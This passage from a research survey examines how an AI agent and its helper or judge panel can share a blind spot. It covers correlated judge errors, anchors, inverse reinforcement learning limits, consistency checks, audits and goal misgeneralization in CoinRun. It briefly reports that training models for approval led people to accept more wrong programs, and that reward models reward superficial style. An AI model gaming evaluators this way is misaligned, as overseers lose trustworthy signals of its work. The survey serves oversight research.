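Low disagreement can even accompany higher risk. Averaging reduces only the judges' private errors, as explained earlier. If the part common to all k judges has variance C and each independent private part has variance V, the panel's average error has variance C + V / k. But

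expected disagreement = V(k − 1) / k

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from the panel's mean. The common part doesn't appear in this formula. Five judges with C = 0 and V = 1 have an expected disagreement of 0.8, and the variance of their average error is 0.2. With C = 1 and V = 0.2, expected disagreement falls to 0.16, but the variance of the average error rises to 1.04. The panel that looks more united is much less reliable.

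The difference matters more when an agent chooses among many plans, because the plan with the highest score is likely to be one the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab show that, for normally distributed errors of variance v and K plans, the panel overrates the winner by at most √(2v ln K) on average, not counting any constant offset. With 32 plans, the limit is about 1.2 points for the first panel and 2.7 for the second. A designer can't calculate this limit from the scores, because v includes the variance of the error that the panel's members share.

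### Measuring the panel against something outside it

An external anchor is a source of truth whose errors do not depend on those of the agent or the helper, such as a measured outcome or an exact checker. With a perfect anchor, a designer could find each judge's error by subtracting the anchor's value from that judge's score. Most anchors have errors too, and subtracting the anchor's value puts its error into every judge's measured error, where it looks exactly like an error that the judges share.

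Afrin and Shihab's correction uses two anchors. Let e be the panel's average error on an answer, and let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of the anchors, all with an average of zero. The designer measures the panel's error against each anchor and multiplies the two results:

(e − η₁)(e − η₂) = e² − eη₁ − eη₂ + η₁η₂

If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the panel's, the last three terms average to zero over many answers. That leaves the average of e², which is the variance of the panel's error, including the part the judges share. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626 as the anchor's noise increased, while the estimate from two anchors stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

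Both anchors must meet the independence condition. If one is a language model that fully shares the judges' misunderstanding, subtracting its value removes the shared part from the measured error, and the product averages to the private part alone. The estimate then misses the shared error even if the other anchor is sound. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, rather than two related language models.

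Their tests with real models show how hard this is in practice. They compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The two models' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests, so a panel could look much better or worse depending on which anchor a designer chose. The researchers also tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the panel's error for the math problems, where one anchor could check the final answer exactly. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical variance estimate was 0.017, which made the guaranteed limit no tighter than the limits of the scoring scale. A useful guarantee would have needed roughly 100,000 pairs, so the correction has worked only in simulation so far.

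Human labels can serve as an anchor under similar conditions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a judge with fallible human labels measures how often it agrees with the person, not how often it is right. If the person and the judge accept the same 40 wrong answers and are right about everything else, the judge scores 100%. A designer who knows the person's error rates can correct for them, but only if the person's errors are independent of the judge's among items with the same true answer.

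### The goal behind a helper's behavior

An agent with a mistaken helper might try to work out what the helper really wants. If it could separate that goal from the helper's mistakes, it could pursue the goal without repeating the mistakes. Researchers call the general method inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behavior and infers the reward that the behavior is meant to earn.

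Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behavior alone cannot support this separation. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Suppose a helper heads right on every CoinRun level, including those with the coin on a ledge. At least four explanations fit:

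- The helper wants the coin but wrongly believes that going right is how to get it.
- It wants to reach the right-hand end and plans perfectly.
- It wants nothing and simply goes right.
- It wants to avoid the right-hand end and always picks the worst possible move.

Any reward fits any behavior, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behavior. More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Without assumptions about the planner, an agent that acts on its best guess can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

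When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and find that this doesn't solve the problem. The last three explanations in the list need little more than a description of the behavior itself, so they are about as short as any explanation can be. Any explanation also has a mirror image, with the opposite reward and the opposite planner, that takes only a few more symbols to describe. So an agent can't use simplicity to determine whether the helper is seeking something or avoiding it.

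Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the crude ones, because it must include the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate. This part of their case is weaker, because an explanation can be long and still be the shortest way to produce the behavior. If people do pursue goals through imperfect planning, a program that imitates them might have to contain both the goals and the planning anyway. The result about mirror images doesn't depend on this conjecture.

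#### Adding assumptions about the person

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. The paper calls these "normative assumptions" and suggests looking for a minimal set to build into AI systems.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two methods. They simulated people with biases such as shortsightedness and overconfidence moving around small grid worlds, and trained a neural network to learn how they planned. One method assumed that the person was close to optimal, so its network was first trained to imitate perfect planning. Acting on the rewards this method inferred earned 86.4% of the maximum on average, compared with 2.6% without the initial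 training. The other method was given the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples and earned 89.5% on the rest.

When the helper may share the agent's proxy goal, it isn't safe to assume either that the helper behaves near-optimally or that the true rewards for some tasks are known. A helper that skillfully heads right is close to optimal for the goal of going right, so an agent that assumes near-optimal behavior will infer that goal. Knowing the true rewards for some tasks would help if the coin had been moved in some of them, but that knowledge would itself be outside information about the right answers.

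In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), the designer states the assumption as a numerical limit on how far each person's behavior may fall short of the best possible. The method then keeps every reward under which the behavior stays within that limit. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true goal. For example, a helper that always heads right collects only about 55% of moved coins, so a designer who declared that it falls at most 10% short would exclude "get the coin" and keep "go right".

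*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers an agent learning from a person who is slightly mistaken about the objective. What the agent learns is about as good as the person's own behavior, and "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias".

### What disagreement proves and agreement does not

Even without knowing the right answer, we can tell that one of two judges is wrong if they give different answers to the same yes-or-no question. But Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) notes in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that agreement doesn't narrow down their scores in the same way, since two judges who agree on every question could have got all of them right, all of them wrong, or anything in between.

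Suppose two judges mark 100 answers as right or wrong and differ on 30 of them. One judge is wrong each time they differ, so at least one has made 15 or more mistakes. If the designer requires 90% accuracy, we know that at least one judge falls short without looking up any correct answers. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into an alarm for larger panels. A program finds every set of scores that is logically consistent with the judges' agreements and disagreements, and the alarm sounds if none meets the requirement.

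The alarm never goes off falsely, but its failure to go off is poor evidence that the judges are good. It won't go off if both judges wrongly accept the same 30 answers and agree on the rest. Measures of uncertainty based on the spread of votes have the same limitation. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that one such measure is zero for any unanimous panel, whether the panel is right or wrong.

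### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Some statistical methods are meant to do more than signal that something is wrong. The best known, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, uses only the judges' verdicts to estimate how often each judge is wrong. It treats the true answer to each question as unknown and looks for the error rates that best explain the verdicts. It assumes that, for any given true answer, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

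A simplified version for yes-or-no questions shows why this can work. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the error rates of three judges, each no worse than guessing, and let a₁₂ be how often judges 1 and 2 agree. If the errors are independent, then

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

The right-hand side contains only rates of agreement, which anyone can count without knowing the right answers. If three independent judges are each wrong on 10% of questions, each pair agrees on 82% of them, and the formula correctly returns 10%.

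Now suppose that the three judges still err on 10% of questions each, but all three get the same 8% of questions wrong. Each pair now agrees about 96% of the time. From that agreement rate, the formula gives an error rate of about 2%, because it counts the shared errors as correct answers.

The result is worse for a judge that doesn't share the misunderstanding. A fourth judge that is right about everything would agree with each of the others on only 90% of questions. The same calculation would give it an error rate of about 8%, four times the estimate for the others. A designer who used these estimates to choose a helper would reject the only judge that could correct the agent.

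Gorbett and colleagues tested the Dawid–Skene method on real models. They used its estimated error rates to set an upper limit on false agreement, then compared that limit with the true rate. On film reviews, the true rate exceeded the limit for about two-thirds of the model pairs. The method did better on some other datasets, but a designer without correct answers would not know whether the limit held.

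*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption and allows the models' errors to depend on one another in any way. As a result, the votes give only a range of possible values for accuracy instead of a single estimate.

### A guaranteed minimum of shared error

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that needs neither correct answers nor independent errors. It gives a minimum for the rate of false agreement, which they call the consistency floor. The steps are:

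1. Pair each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, pair "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" with "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two".
2. Ask each judge about both claims separately.
3. Count the pairs in which both judges accept both claims.
4. Divide this count by the total number of pairs.

Each pair contains exactly one false claim, so a judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If both judges accept both claims in a pair, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The share of pairs where this happens is therefore a minimum for the share of false claims that both judges accept.

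In the paper's example, two judges see 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true claim. We assume the judges answer the other 90 pairs correctly.

| Verdicts of both judges | Pairs | Shared error? | What the designer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both claims | 6 | Yes | A contradiction, so a certain error |
| Accept only the false claim | 4 | Yes | Two consistent judges who agree |
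| Accept only the true claim | 90 | No | Two consistent judges who agree |

False agreement is 10%, and the floor is 6%. The other 4 points are what the paper calls shared flips, in which both judges swap true and false. A flip looks the same as a correct verdict, so the designer can't tell which 4 of the remaining 94 pairs are wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that nobody can establish a higher minimum without correct answers or further assumptions. The only certain maximum is the share of pairs in which both judges accept the same claim. In the example, they do so in all 100 pairs, so false agreement could be anywhere from 6% to 100%.

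The guarantee also depends on the two statements in each pair contradicting each other. "This route is safe" and "this route is fast" can both be true, so a judge that accepts both may be right. The researchers built their pairs from the structure of existing datasets, but someone checking a working agent would have to write each statement's negation or have a model do it.

### Reading outputs and activations

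The study compared 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of true and false claims. The floor calculation excluded one dataset, built around popular misconceptions, which had no suitable complements. The researchers measured each model's verdict in two ways. The first was its output, the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. The second was a probe, a simple linear classifier applied to the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes the claim. They trained the probes on claims with known answers.

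If two models give the same wrong output for different internal reasons, their probes might err on different claims. The probes did share fewer errors than the outputs. With one type of probe, false agreement was 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for outputs adjusted to accept claims as often as the probes do. Without that adjustment, the figure for outputs was 30.2%, because the models answered "Yes" too often.

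The gain came from the probes' greater accuracy. The false-agreement formula given earlier has one part for errors that overlap by chance and another for correlated errors. Using probes instead of outputs cut the chance part from 9.3% to 5.4%, but the correlated part only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The error correlation was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for outputs, so the probes' mistakes were no more independent than the outputs' mistakes.

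The same division explains why choosing models from different families helped so little. Correlated errors made up only about half of false agreement, so a moderate fall in correlation reduced false agreement by roughly one percentage point. With a second type of probe, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family but slightly more false agreement (8.9% compared with 8.4%). False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a designer would learn far more by measuring the specific pair than by checking who made the models.

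#### Looking for the mistaken agreements

A minimum rate doesn't show which of the agreed claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on the activations of both models to pick out the false agreements. On claims from the training dataset, it ranked a false agreement above a correct one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On datasets not used in training, the figure fell to 64% to 66%, depending on which type of probe they used. In some cases the detector did worse than guessing, so reviewers who relied on it would have checked the wrong claims.

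A detector that read only one model's activations did as well as the one that read both models' activations, and an ordinary probe trained to separate true from false claims did better than either, at 90%. The detector seems to have been finding signs of each model's own errors rather than a sign specific to errors that two models share.

A simpler method, which needs no examples of false agreement, ranks the agreed claims by how close the less certain of the two probes was to changing its verdict. Within a dataset, it scored 77% to the trained detector's 73% with one type of probe, and 71% to 82% with the other. On average, reviewing the least certain tenth of agreed claims turned up false ones more than twice as often as reviewing claims at random.

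These results are consistent with the limit that Afrin and Shihab proved, because the probes had learned from claims with known answers, which is information from outside the panel. The limit applies again where those answers do not cover the kind of mistake the models make.

### The same wrong rule, applied consistently

The floor accounts for a larger share of false agreement when judges are too agreeable. At their own thresholds, the models often accepted both claims in a pair, and the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. After the adjustment for this bias, its share fell to between 30% and 78%.

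Two judges with a shared proxy are the opposite case. Suppose an agent and its helper both believe that going right wins in CoinRun. On each of 100 levels with a coin on a ledge, someone asks them about two claims: "going right will get the coin" and "going right will not get the coin". Both accept the first and reject the second every time. If going right misses the coin on all 100 levels, false agreement is 100% and the floor is zero.

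The other methods do no better. The two judges never disagree, so Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm never goes off. A method that estimates accuracy from agreement can treat them as nearly perfect. Ranking their verdicts by certainty helps little if both are equally sure about every level. Because both judges carefully follow the same simple rule, their answers contain none of the traces that random slips would leave.

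The study by Gorbett and colleagues contains some evidence for this effect. They trained some probes on both claims in each pair, which pushed the probes towards consistent verdicts, and others on only one claim from each pair. The table shows the results for one type of probe. The remaining false agreements were mixed cases, in which one probe gave contradictory verdicts on the pair and the other got both claims wrong.

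| Dataset | Trained on one claim: counted by the floor | Shared flips | Trained on both claims: counted by the floor | Shared flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual statements | 98% | 0% | 48% | 18% |
| Questions about a passage | 62% | 12% | 37% | 25% |
| Whether one text follows from another | 60% | 16% | 39% | 23% |
| Film reviews | 59% | 17% | 37% | 30% |

With the other type of probe, training on both claims sharply reduced the floor's share of false agreements on the middle two datasets and hardly changed it on the other two. The most extreme case was questions about a passage, where the floor covered 5% of false agreements, while 73% were shared flips.

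A low floor can therefore mean that two judges share few errors, or that they make their errors consistently. Developers have good reasons to train models not to contradict themselves, but if that training leaves a shared misunderstanding in place, it removes contradictions that would have revealed some of the errors.

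## Which tests bring a shared blind spot to light?

If an agent and its helper consistently apply the same wrong rule, their answers alone can't reveal the mistake. A test needs something from outside the pair, such as a known correct answer or a kind of case that neither has seen.

### Audits against known answers

In an audit, someone picks cases at random, finds out the right answers, and compares them with the answers on which the agent and helper agreed. If a share f of all cases are shared failures, the chance that n random checks miss every one of them is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs

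n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

For rare failures, this is about 3/f. It takes 149 checks if 2% of cases fail and 2,995 if one in a thousand does.

Actual failure rates vary widely. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, solve the same problems separately, and counted how often all four gave the same wrong answer. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a much rarer failure. At most one web page in a thousand contains hate speech, so a filter that catches 95% of those pages misses at most about one page in every 20,000 it checks.

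| Failure | Share of cases | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Four models give the same wrong answer, broad knowledge test | 14.3% | 20 |
| The same, graduate-level science | 3.0% | 99 |
| The same, competition mathematics | 0.4% | 748 |
| A filter passes a page with hate speech | 0.005% | 59,914 |

These numbers are valid only if the sample comes from the setting where the agent works. An audit of 3,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end would find no failures. The numbers also depend on the auditor recognizing every failure. At a failure rate of 2%, an auditor who overlooks half of the failures needs 299 checks instead of 149, and one who shares the agent's proxy goal will never find any.

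An auditor can save effort by starting with the riskiest cases. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* ranks a panel's verdicts by risk without using correct answers. The risk score rises when the judges are unsure, when one judge's confidence doesn't fit the others' verdicts, and when verdicts change with the order of the answers or the grading instructions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a panel of 17 judges was wrong on 23.0% of items, but on only 6.2% of the half with the lowest risk scores. Reviewing the other half would have caught about 86% of the panel's errors.

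The risk score is likely to miss a proxy for the goal that the judges share, because judges that confidently apply the same rule, whatever the order of the answers, get a low score. Some of the checks therefore have to stay random.

An auditor can also look for shared mistakes in old benchmark results, since benchmarks come with official answers. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models' answers with the official ones on 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, all the usable answers agreed with one another but not with the official answer. Either the models share a mistake or the official answer is wrong, and a person has to look at the question to find out which.

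### Cases that separate the proxy from the goal

Random checks must cover many cases because the revealing ones are rare. A designer who builds revealing cases on purpose needs far fewer tests. The CoinRun agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested missed about 41% of moved coins, so six levels with moved coins are enough for a 95% chance of seeing a miss. If only one level in a thousand had a moved coin, an auditor who picked levels at random would need more than 7,000 for the same chance.

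With text, researchers can separate the intended goal from the suspected cue by making small edits. In a contrast set, they change an example just enough to change the right answer, while leaving the cue in place. A counterfactual edit can also remove the cue without changing the right answer. An agent that has learned the intended goal should change its verdict when the right answer changes and keep it when only the cue does. Testing the helper on the same edits shows whether it relies on the same cue.

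When an edit affects only the cue, the designer can use it without knowing the right answer, as long as the edit leaves that answer unchanged. One such edit is reversing the order of two answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed, and a weak judge changed 32%. Padding an answer with harmless filler also biased verdicts, at a rate of 54.7% for the weak judge and roughly 13% for the stronger ones.

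Edits are harder to control when the cue is part of the writing, because a rewrite that removes a confident tone, for example, may also remove some content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests each suspected cue in both directions, adding it to the answer that a reward model scored lower and removing it from the one scored higher. If both edits move the score as expected, the cue is more likely to be the cause. Some answers can't be edited cleanly. *DynaCF* (2026), which measures how much a reward model's preferences depend on surface style, gives these answers a sensitivity of zero, the same value it gives answers where style made no difference.

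#### Someone has to suspect the proxy

The more serious objection to these tests is that designers only vary a feature if they suspect it matters. Bharadwaj and colleagues could measure reward models' preference for five superficial features because they had chosen those features beforehand. In CoinRun, a designer who believed that the goal was to reach the wall would see no reason to move the coin.

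Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, hand part of this work to language models. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older text models, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that can check any example for the pattern.
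2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go along with a particular answer in two separate parts of the data.
3. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern but keep the right answer, and a model from another family checks the edit.
4. If the tested model's probability for the associated answer falls after the edit, the tested model relies on the pattern.

The procedure found ten patterns in the data, including negation and words that appear in both sentences. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the tenth, although it was strongly linked to one answer, so a correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it.

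BERT's nine patterns included all six of RoBERTa's. If BERT were the agent and RoBERTa the helper, RoBERTa might catch mistakes that come from the other three patterns, while the six they have in common could produce a shared blind spot. The experiment did not measure how often the two models failed together, but it shows that a designer can compare the models' shortcuts one by one.

In a sample of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the right answer. The method misses shortcuts that nobody can write as a simple check, such as a preference for certain topics or styles. It also depends on what the proposing model treats as irrelevant. If that model treated "go right" as the task itself, it probably wouldn't list it as a shortcut.

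### Searching for unsuspected proxies

Several rules can fit the same training data, so another approach is to learn more than one of them on purpose. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced DivDis, which trains one network with several outputs. The outputs must all fit the labeled examples but should differ on unlabeled examples from the new setting. Someone then picks the right output with a little extra supervision. A related method, D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains models to disagree with one another on unlabeled cases. It can work even if the spurious cue matches the right answer perfectly in training, as the coin's position does in CoinRun.

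A helper trained this way could be much more useful than a copy of the agent. Given unlabeled levels with moved coins, one model might run to the right while the other goes for the coin. The levels where they behave differently reveal the blind spot, and the designer can find them without already suspecting a problem. Armstrong and colleagues' agent used the same idea when it showed a person two guesses about the reward.

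One of the models has to learn the true rule, and whether one does depends on the unlabeled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) proves this for a simple artificial task. On that task, a version of DivDis finds the true rule only if the cue and the right answer are unrelated in the unlabeled data, and D-BAT finds it only if they always conflict. Suppose half of the unlabeled levels still have the coin at the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" agree on those levels, so a model that must disagree with "go right" everywhere can't learn "get the coin". Even if one model learns the true rule, someone who knows the goal must choose that model.

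#### A program that looks for bad levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used a program to search for revealing levels during training. Their agent was a mouse looking for cheese that was nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. The program favored mazes where the mouse had high regret, meaning the best possible reward minus the reward the mouse got. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the program picks more of those mazes without any description of the proxy goal of reaching the corner.

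With ordinary training, the mouse learned to find the cheese only when about 10% of the mazes had it away from the corner. With each of the regret-based methods, 1% was enough. The best version worked in all three games at every share the researchers tried, down to one maze in 100,000. But it used an exact calculation of the best possible reward, which designers seldom have. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one version that estimated the best reward from experience did worse than ordinary training.

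The search also needs a correct reward in the unusual mazes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. If the reward came from a helper that mistook the corner for the goal, the mouse's measured regret would be zero in every maze, and the search would find nothing.

#### People who are paid to find errors

Attenberg and colleagues asked online workers to find web pages that a filter would misclassify. They paid one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for an error, paying the most for errors the filter was most confident about. Among pages submitted against the hate-speech filter, 27% were errors, compared with 9% in a standard check that sampled evenly across the filter's confidence levels. For an adult-content filter, the figures were more than 25%, compared with 16% in the standard check. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the filter was completely confident that an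 offensive page was harmless.

The researchers needed several attempts to get workers to look for the right errors. At first, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had flagged, because those were easy to find. The researchers then asked separately for offensive pages that the filter had passed. Some workers also cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the filter was wrong.

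To prevent this, trusted human judges decided which submissions were real errors. But a shared blind spot could return if the judges and the filter both mistook a coded insult for an innocent phrase. A worker who recognized the insult would then earn no bonus and would probably stop submitting such pages.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automate the choice of what to check. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on black dogs and on cats that were not black. Such a classifier can learn to rely on color and confidently label a white dog as a cat. Their search sorts the classifier's high-confidence cases into groups with similar features. A person checks one case from each group, and the search then returns more often to groups where errors turned up. In this experiment, the search concentrated on white and brown dogs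 and made fewer checks on white cats, which were in the training data. It also made better use of its checks than random sampling.

The same search could run on cases where an agent and its helper confidently agree. It works only if the errors cluster and the available features can describe the cluster, which is plausible when the shared mistake is a simple proxy for the goal. It also assumes the person's labels are correct. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines this kind of search with crowd work by giving workers simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions. For example, a worker who reads the rule "black means dog" knows to look for pictures that break it.

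#### Asking a language model what could go wrong

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, showed GPT-4 Turbo how an agent moved through mazes with cheese in or near the upper right corner. They explained the setup and asked how the agent's training might fail to carry over to other mazes. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable, even though it couldn't solve the mazes itself.

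Correcting the agent was harder than identifying the proxy. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the agent's attempts at mazes where the cheese was placed at random, then used GPT-4's preferences as the reward for the rest of training. They repeated this for different sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training. Compared with the ordinary reward, the agent did better in new mazes for seven sizes and about as well for three. It did no better when the cheese was always in the same spot, which is the case most like CoinRun.

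Unlike a helper that shares the agent's proxy and has only seen the agent's levels, GPT-4 had learned about mice and cheese from other sources and was asked to look for a failure to generalize. A language model's suggestions still need checking, since it may list failures that never happen. *ProbeLLM* (2026) automates the search for recurring failures in language models and grounds it in verifiable evidence. It found a much broader range of failures than fixed benchmarks did.

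### Reading the agent's internal features

A person can also look inside the agent to see what it responds to. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature stands for. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues used these features to find what a classifier relied on, and a person then switched off the ones that seemed irrelevant to the task.

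A person can examine what an agent or grader responds to without an example in which the proxy and the goal call for different behavior. Before anyone moves the coin, someone could notice that a CoinRun agent responds to the right-hand wall. Judging the reason for an answer may also be easier than judging the answer itself. A reviewer who would accept a polished but wrong answer might still object on learning that the grader rewards polish.

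Later work applies the idea to reward models. *SteerRM* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to reduce their biases, and cites a benchmark on which many reward models did little better than guessing when style did not indicate quality. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, find neurons that are active when an answer has a certain feature, such as great length, and suppress them. Changing fewer than 2% of the neurons made the reward models less sensitive to several such features. On two chat benchmarks, models trained on the preferences of these small reward models did about as well as models trained with a leading 70-billion-parameter reward model. But Shinoda and colleagues define the unwanted features in advance, so their method removes proxies that someone already suspects.

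Inspecting the agent's features can make things worse if the person shares the agent's shortcut. Someone who thinks the aim of CoinRun is to reach the wall will keep the feature for the wall and may switch off one for the coin because it seems decorative. That would remove the last trace of the intended goal. The CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues studied may have no such trace. In that case, a person who knew the goal could find the proxy and switch it off, but the agent would still need new training to learn about coins.

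### Helpers and outcomes with different information

A second helper is most useful if it knows something the first doesn't. Choosing a model from another company doesn't ensure this. *When the Judge Changes* found that mixing model families did not make judges' errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt. The judges that Rao and Callison-Burch compared also read the same written criteria. In one set of 12 confident errors on learners' essays, all five judges gave the lowest possible level in ten cases. A teacher who knew how the human raters had applied those criteria would know something the judges could not learn by rereading the text.

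Helpers with opposite biases can also be useful. *BayesJudge* (2026) simulated judges that help estimate how reliably people rate answers. Two weak judges, one favoring the first answer and one favoring the last, gave an estimation error of 0.082. Pairing a strong, unbiased judge with one of the weak ones gave 0.110 or 0.130, and using all three gave 0.089. The method can separate a preference for position from real quality because it swaps the order of the answers, but nobody can arrange an opposite bias for a proxy they haven't discovered.

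*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) includes a prompt meant to make a model offset people's forecasting errors. It tells the model to estimate the error in their forecast and adjust by double that amount in the opposite direction. If people say 70% and the right figure is 60%, the model should answer 50%, so that the average of the two is correct. A model that shares the people's mistake would estimate their error as zero and repeat the 70%.

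Measured outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. Attenberg and colleagues distinguish tasks that eventually reveal the truth from those that don't. A customer will usually report a fraudulent payment that a bank's model missed, but a company may never find out that its filter passed a page with hate speech. Waiting for results can't replace an audit for the second kind of task.

The designer also has to measure the right outcome. Counting collected coins would soon expose an agent and helper that always go right, but counting how many characters reach the end of the level would show excellent results, because it measures the proxy.

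#### Correcting a panel with human labels

When outcomes are unavailable, a small set of human labels can correct the scores that judges give. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this for a single judge. If the judge accepts a share c of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, then

true accuracy = (grade − b) / (c − b)

Suppose human labels show that a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. An agent that is right half the time would get a grade of 60%, and the formula would correct that to 50%. The correction removes the judge's bias from the average, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

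The correction also becomes outdated if the agent changes. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training for approval raised the share of wrong programs that people accepted from about 30% to 48%. If the same happened to this judge, the agent's grade would rise to 69% without any improvement in its work. The formula, with the old value of b, would put the agent's accuracy at 65%.

Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, correct the scores of whole panels of judges. They use the judges' plentiful scores to describe each model and each task with a few numbers, then use a small set of human labels to learn how people weigh those numbers. On three real benchmarks, this method predicted human ratings better than methods that used human labels alone.

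They also simulated panels of 20 judges whose shared bias made them all measure something other than what the person wanted, and corrected the panels' scores with 100 or 400 human labels. If the judges also differed enough from one another, the estimates were as good as those from a panel of unrelated judges. This was true even when the judges preferred the opposite of what the person wanted, because the human labels showed that the scores had to be reversed.

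The correction worked less well when the judges were nearly copies of one another and their common standard was partly or wholly unrelated to the person's. In the worst case, with 400 human labels, the error was about twice that of the unrelated judges. An example of such a panel is twenty copies of a helper that scores every plan by how far to the right it leads. Their scores contain almost no information about the coin, so human labels can do little to correct them.

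The simulation treats the person's labels as the standard, so it can't correct a mistake that the person shares. Randomly chosen labels can also miss the rare cases that would reveal a mistake. If the proxy and the goal give different answers in one case in a thousand, 400 random labels have only a 33% chance of including even one such case. The correction would then rest almost entirely on cases where the proxy and the goal give the same answer.

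## What should an agent do if its helper may share its mistake?

A designer can use audits and tests to detect a shared blind spot, but an agent in the middle of a level still has to act. Suppose the coin is on a ledge again, the agent is unsure which way to go, and its helper answers "go right". The agent's best response depends on whether the helper overlooked the coin or believes the goal is to reach the right-hand wall.

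### Asking which goal is meant

An agent that keeps several candidate goals can ask a better question. It lists the goals that fit all its training levels, such as "get the coin" and "reach the wall". It finds a situation where those goals require different actions and asks the helper which outcome is intended. Asking about a picture of a coin at the wall would be useless, because that outcome satisfies both goals.

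The improved agent that Armstrong and colleagues built works much like this. It explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving reward, and formed its two guesses by comparing what it saw there with scenes from training. The researchers also tested a "prudent" version that asked nobody and pursued the average of the two goals. The table gives the share of moved coins collected under each policy. The entries marked "about 59%" assume that an agent told to head for the wall performs like the ordinary agent.

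| Policy | Helper recognizes the coin once it is pointed out | Helper believes in "go right" |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which way to move | about 59% | about 59% |
| Ask which goal is meant | 71.70% | about 59% |
| Pursue both goals without asking | 65.42% | 65.42% |

Asking about goals works if the helper already knows what coins are for. A person may say "go right" because the path is clear, but pick the coin when shown the two pictures. A helper that has seen only levels where the coin is at the wall would pick the wall. With these figures, asking is better than pursuing both goals only if the helper picks the coin at least slightly more than half the time.

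The agent also can't ask about a goal it has never considered. The CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues studied apparently didn't represent the coin, so "get the coin" could not have been among the goals it considered.

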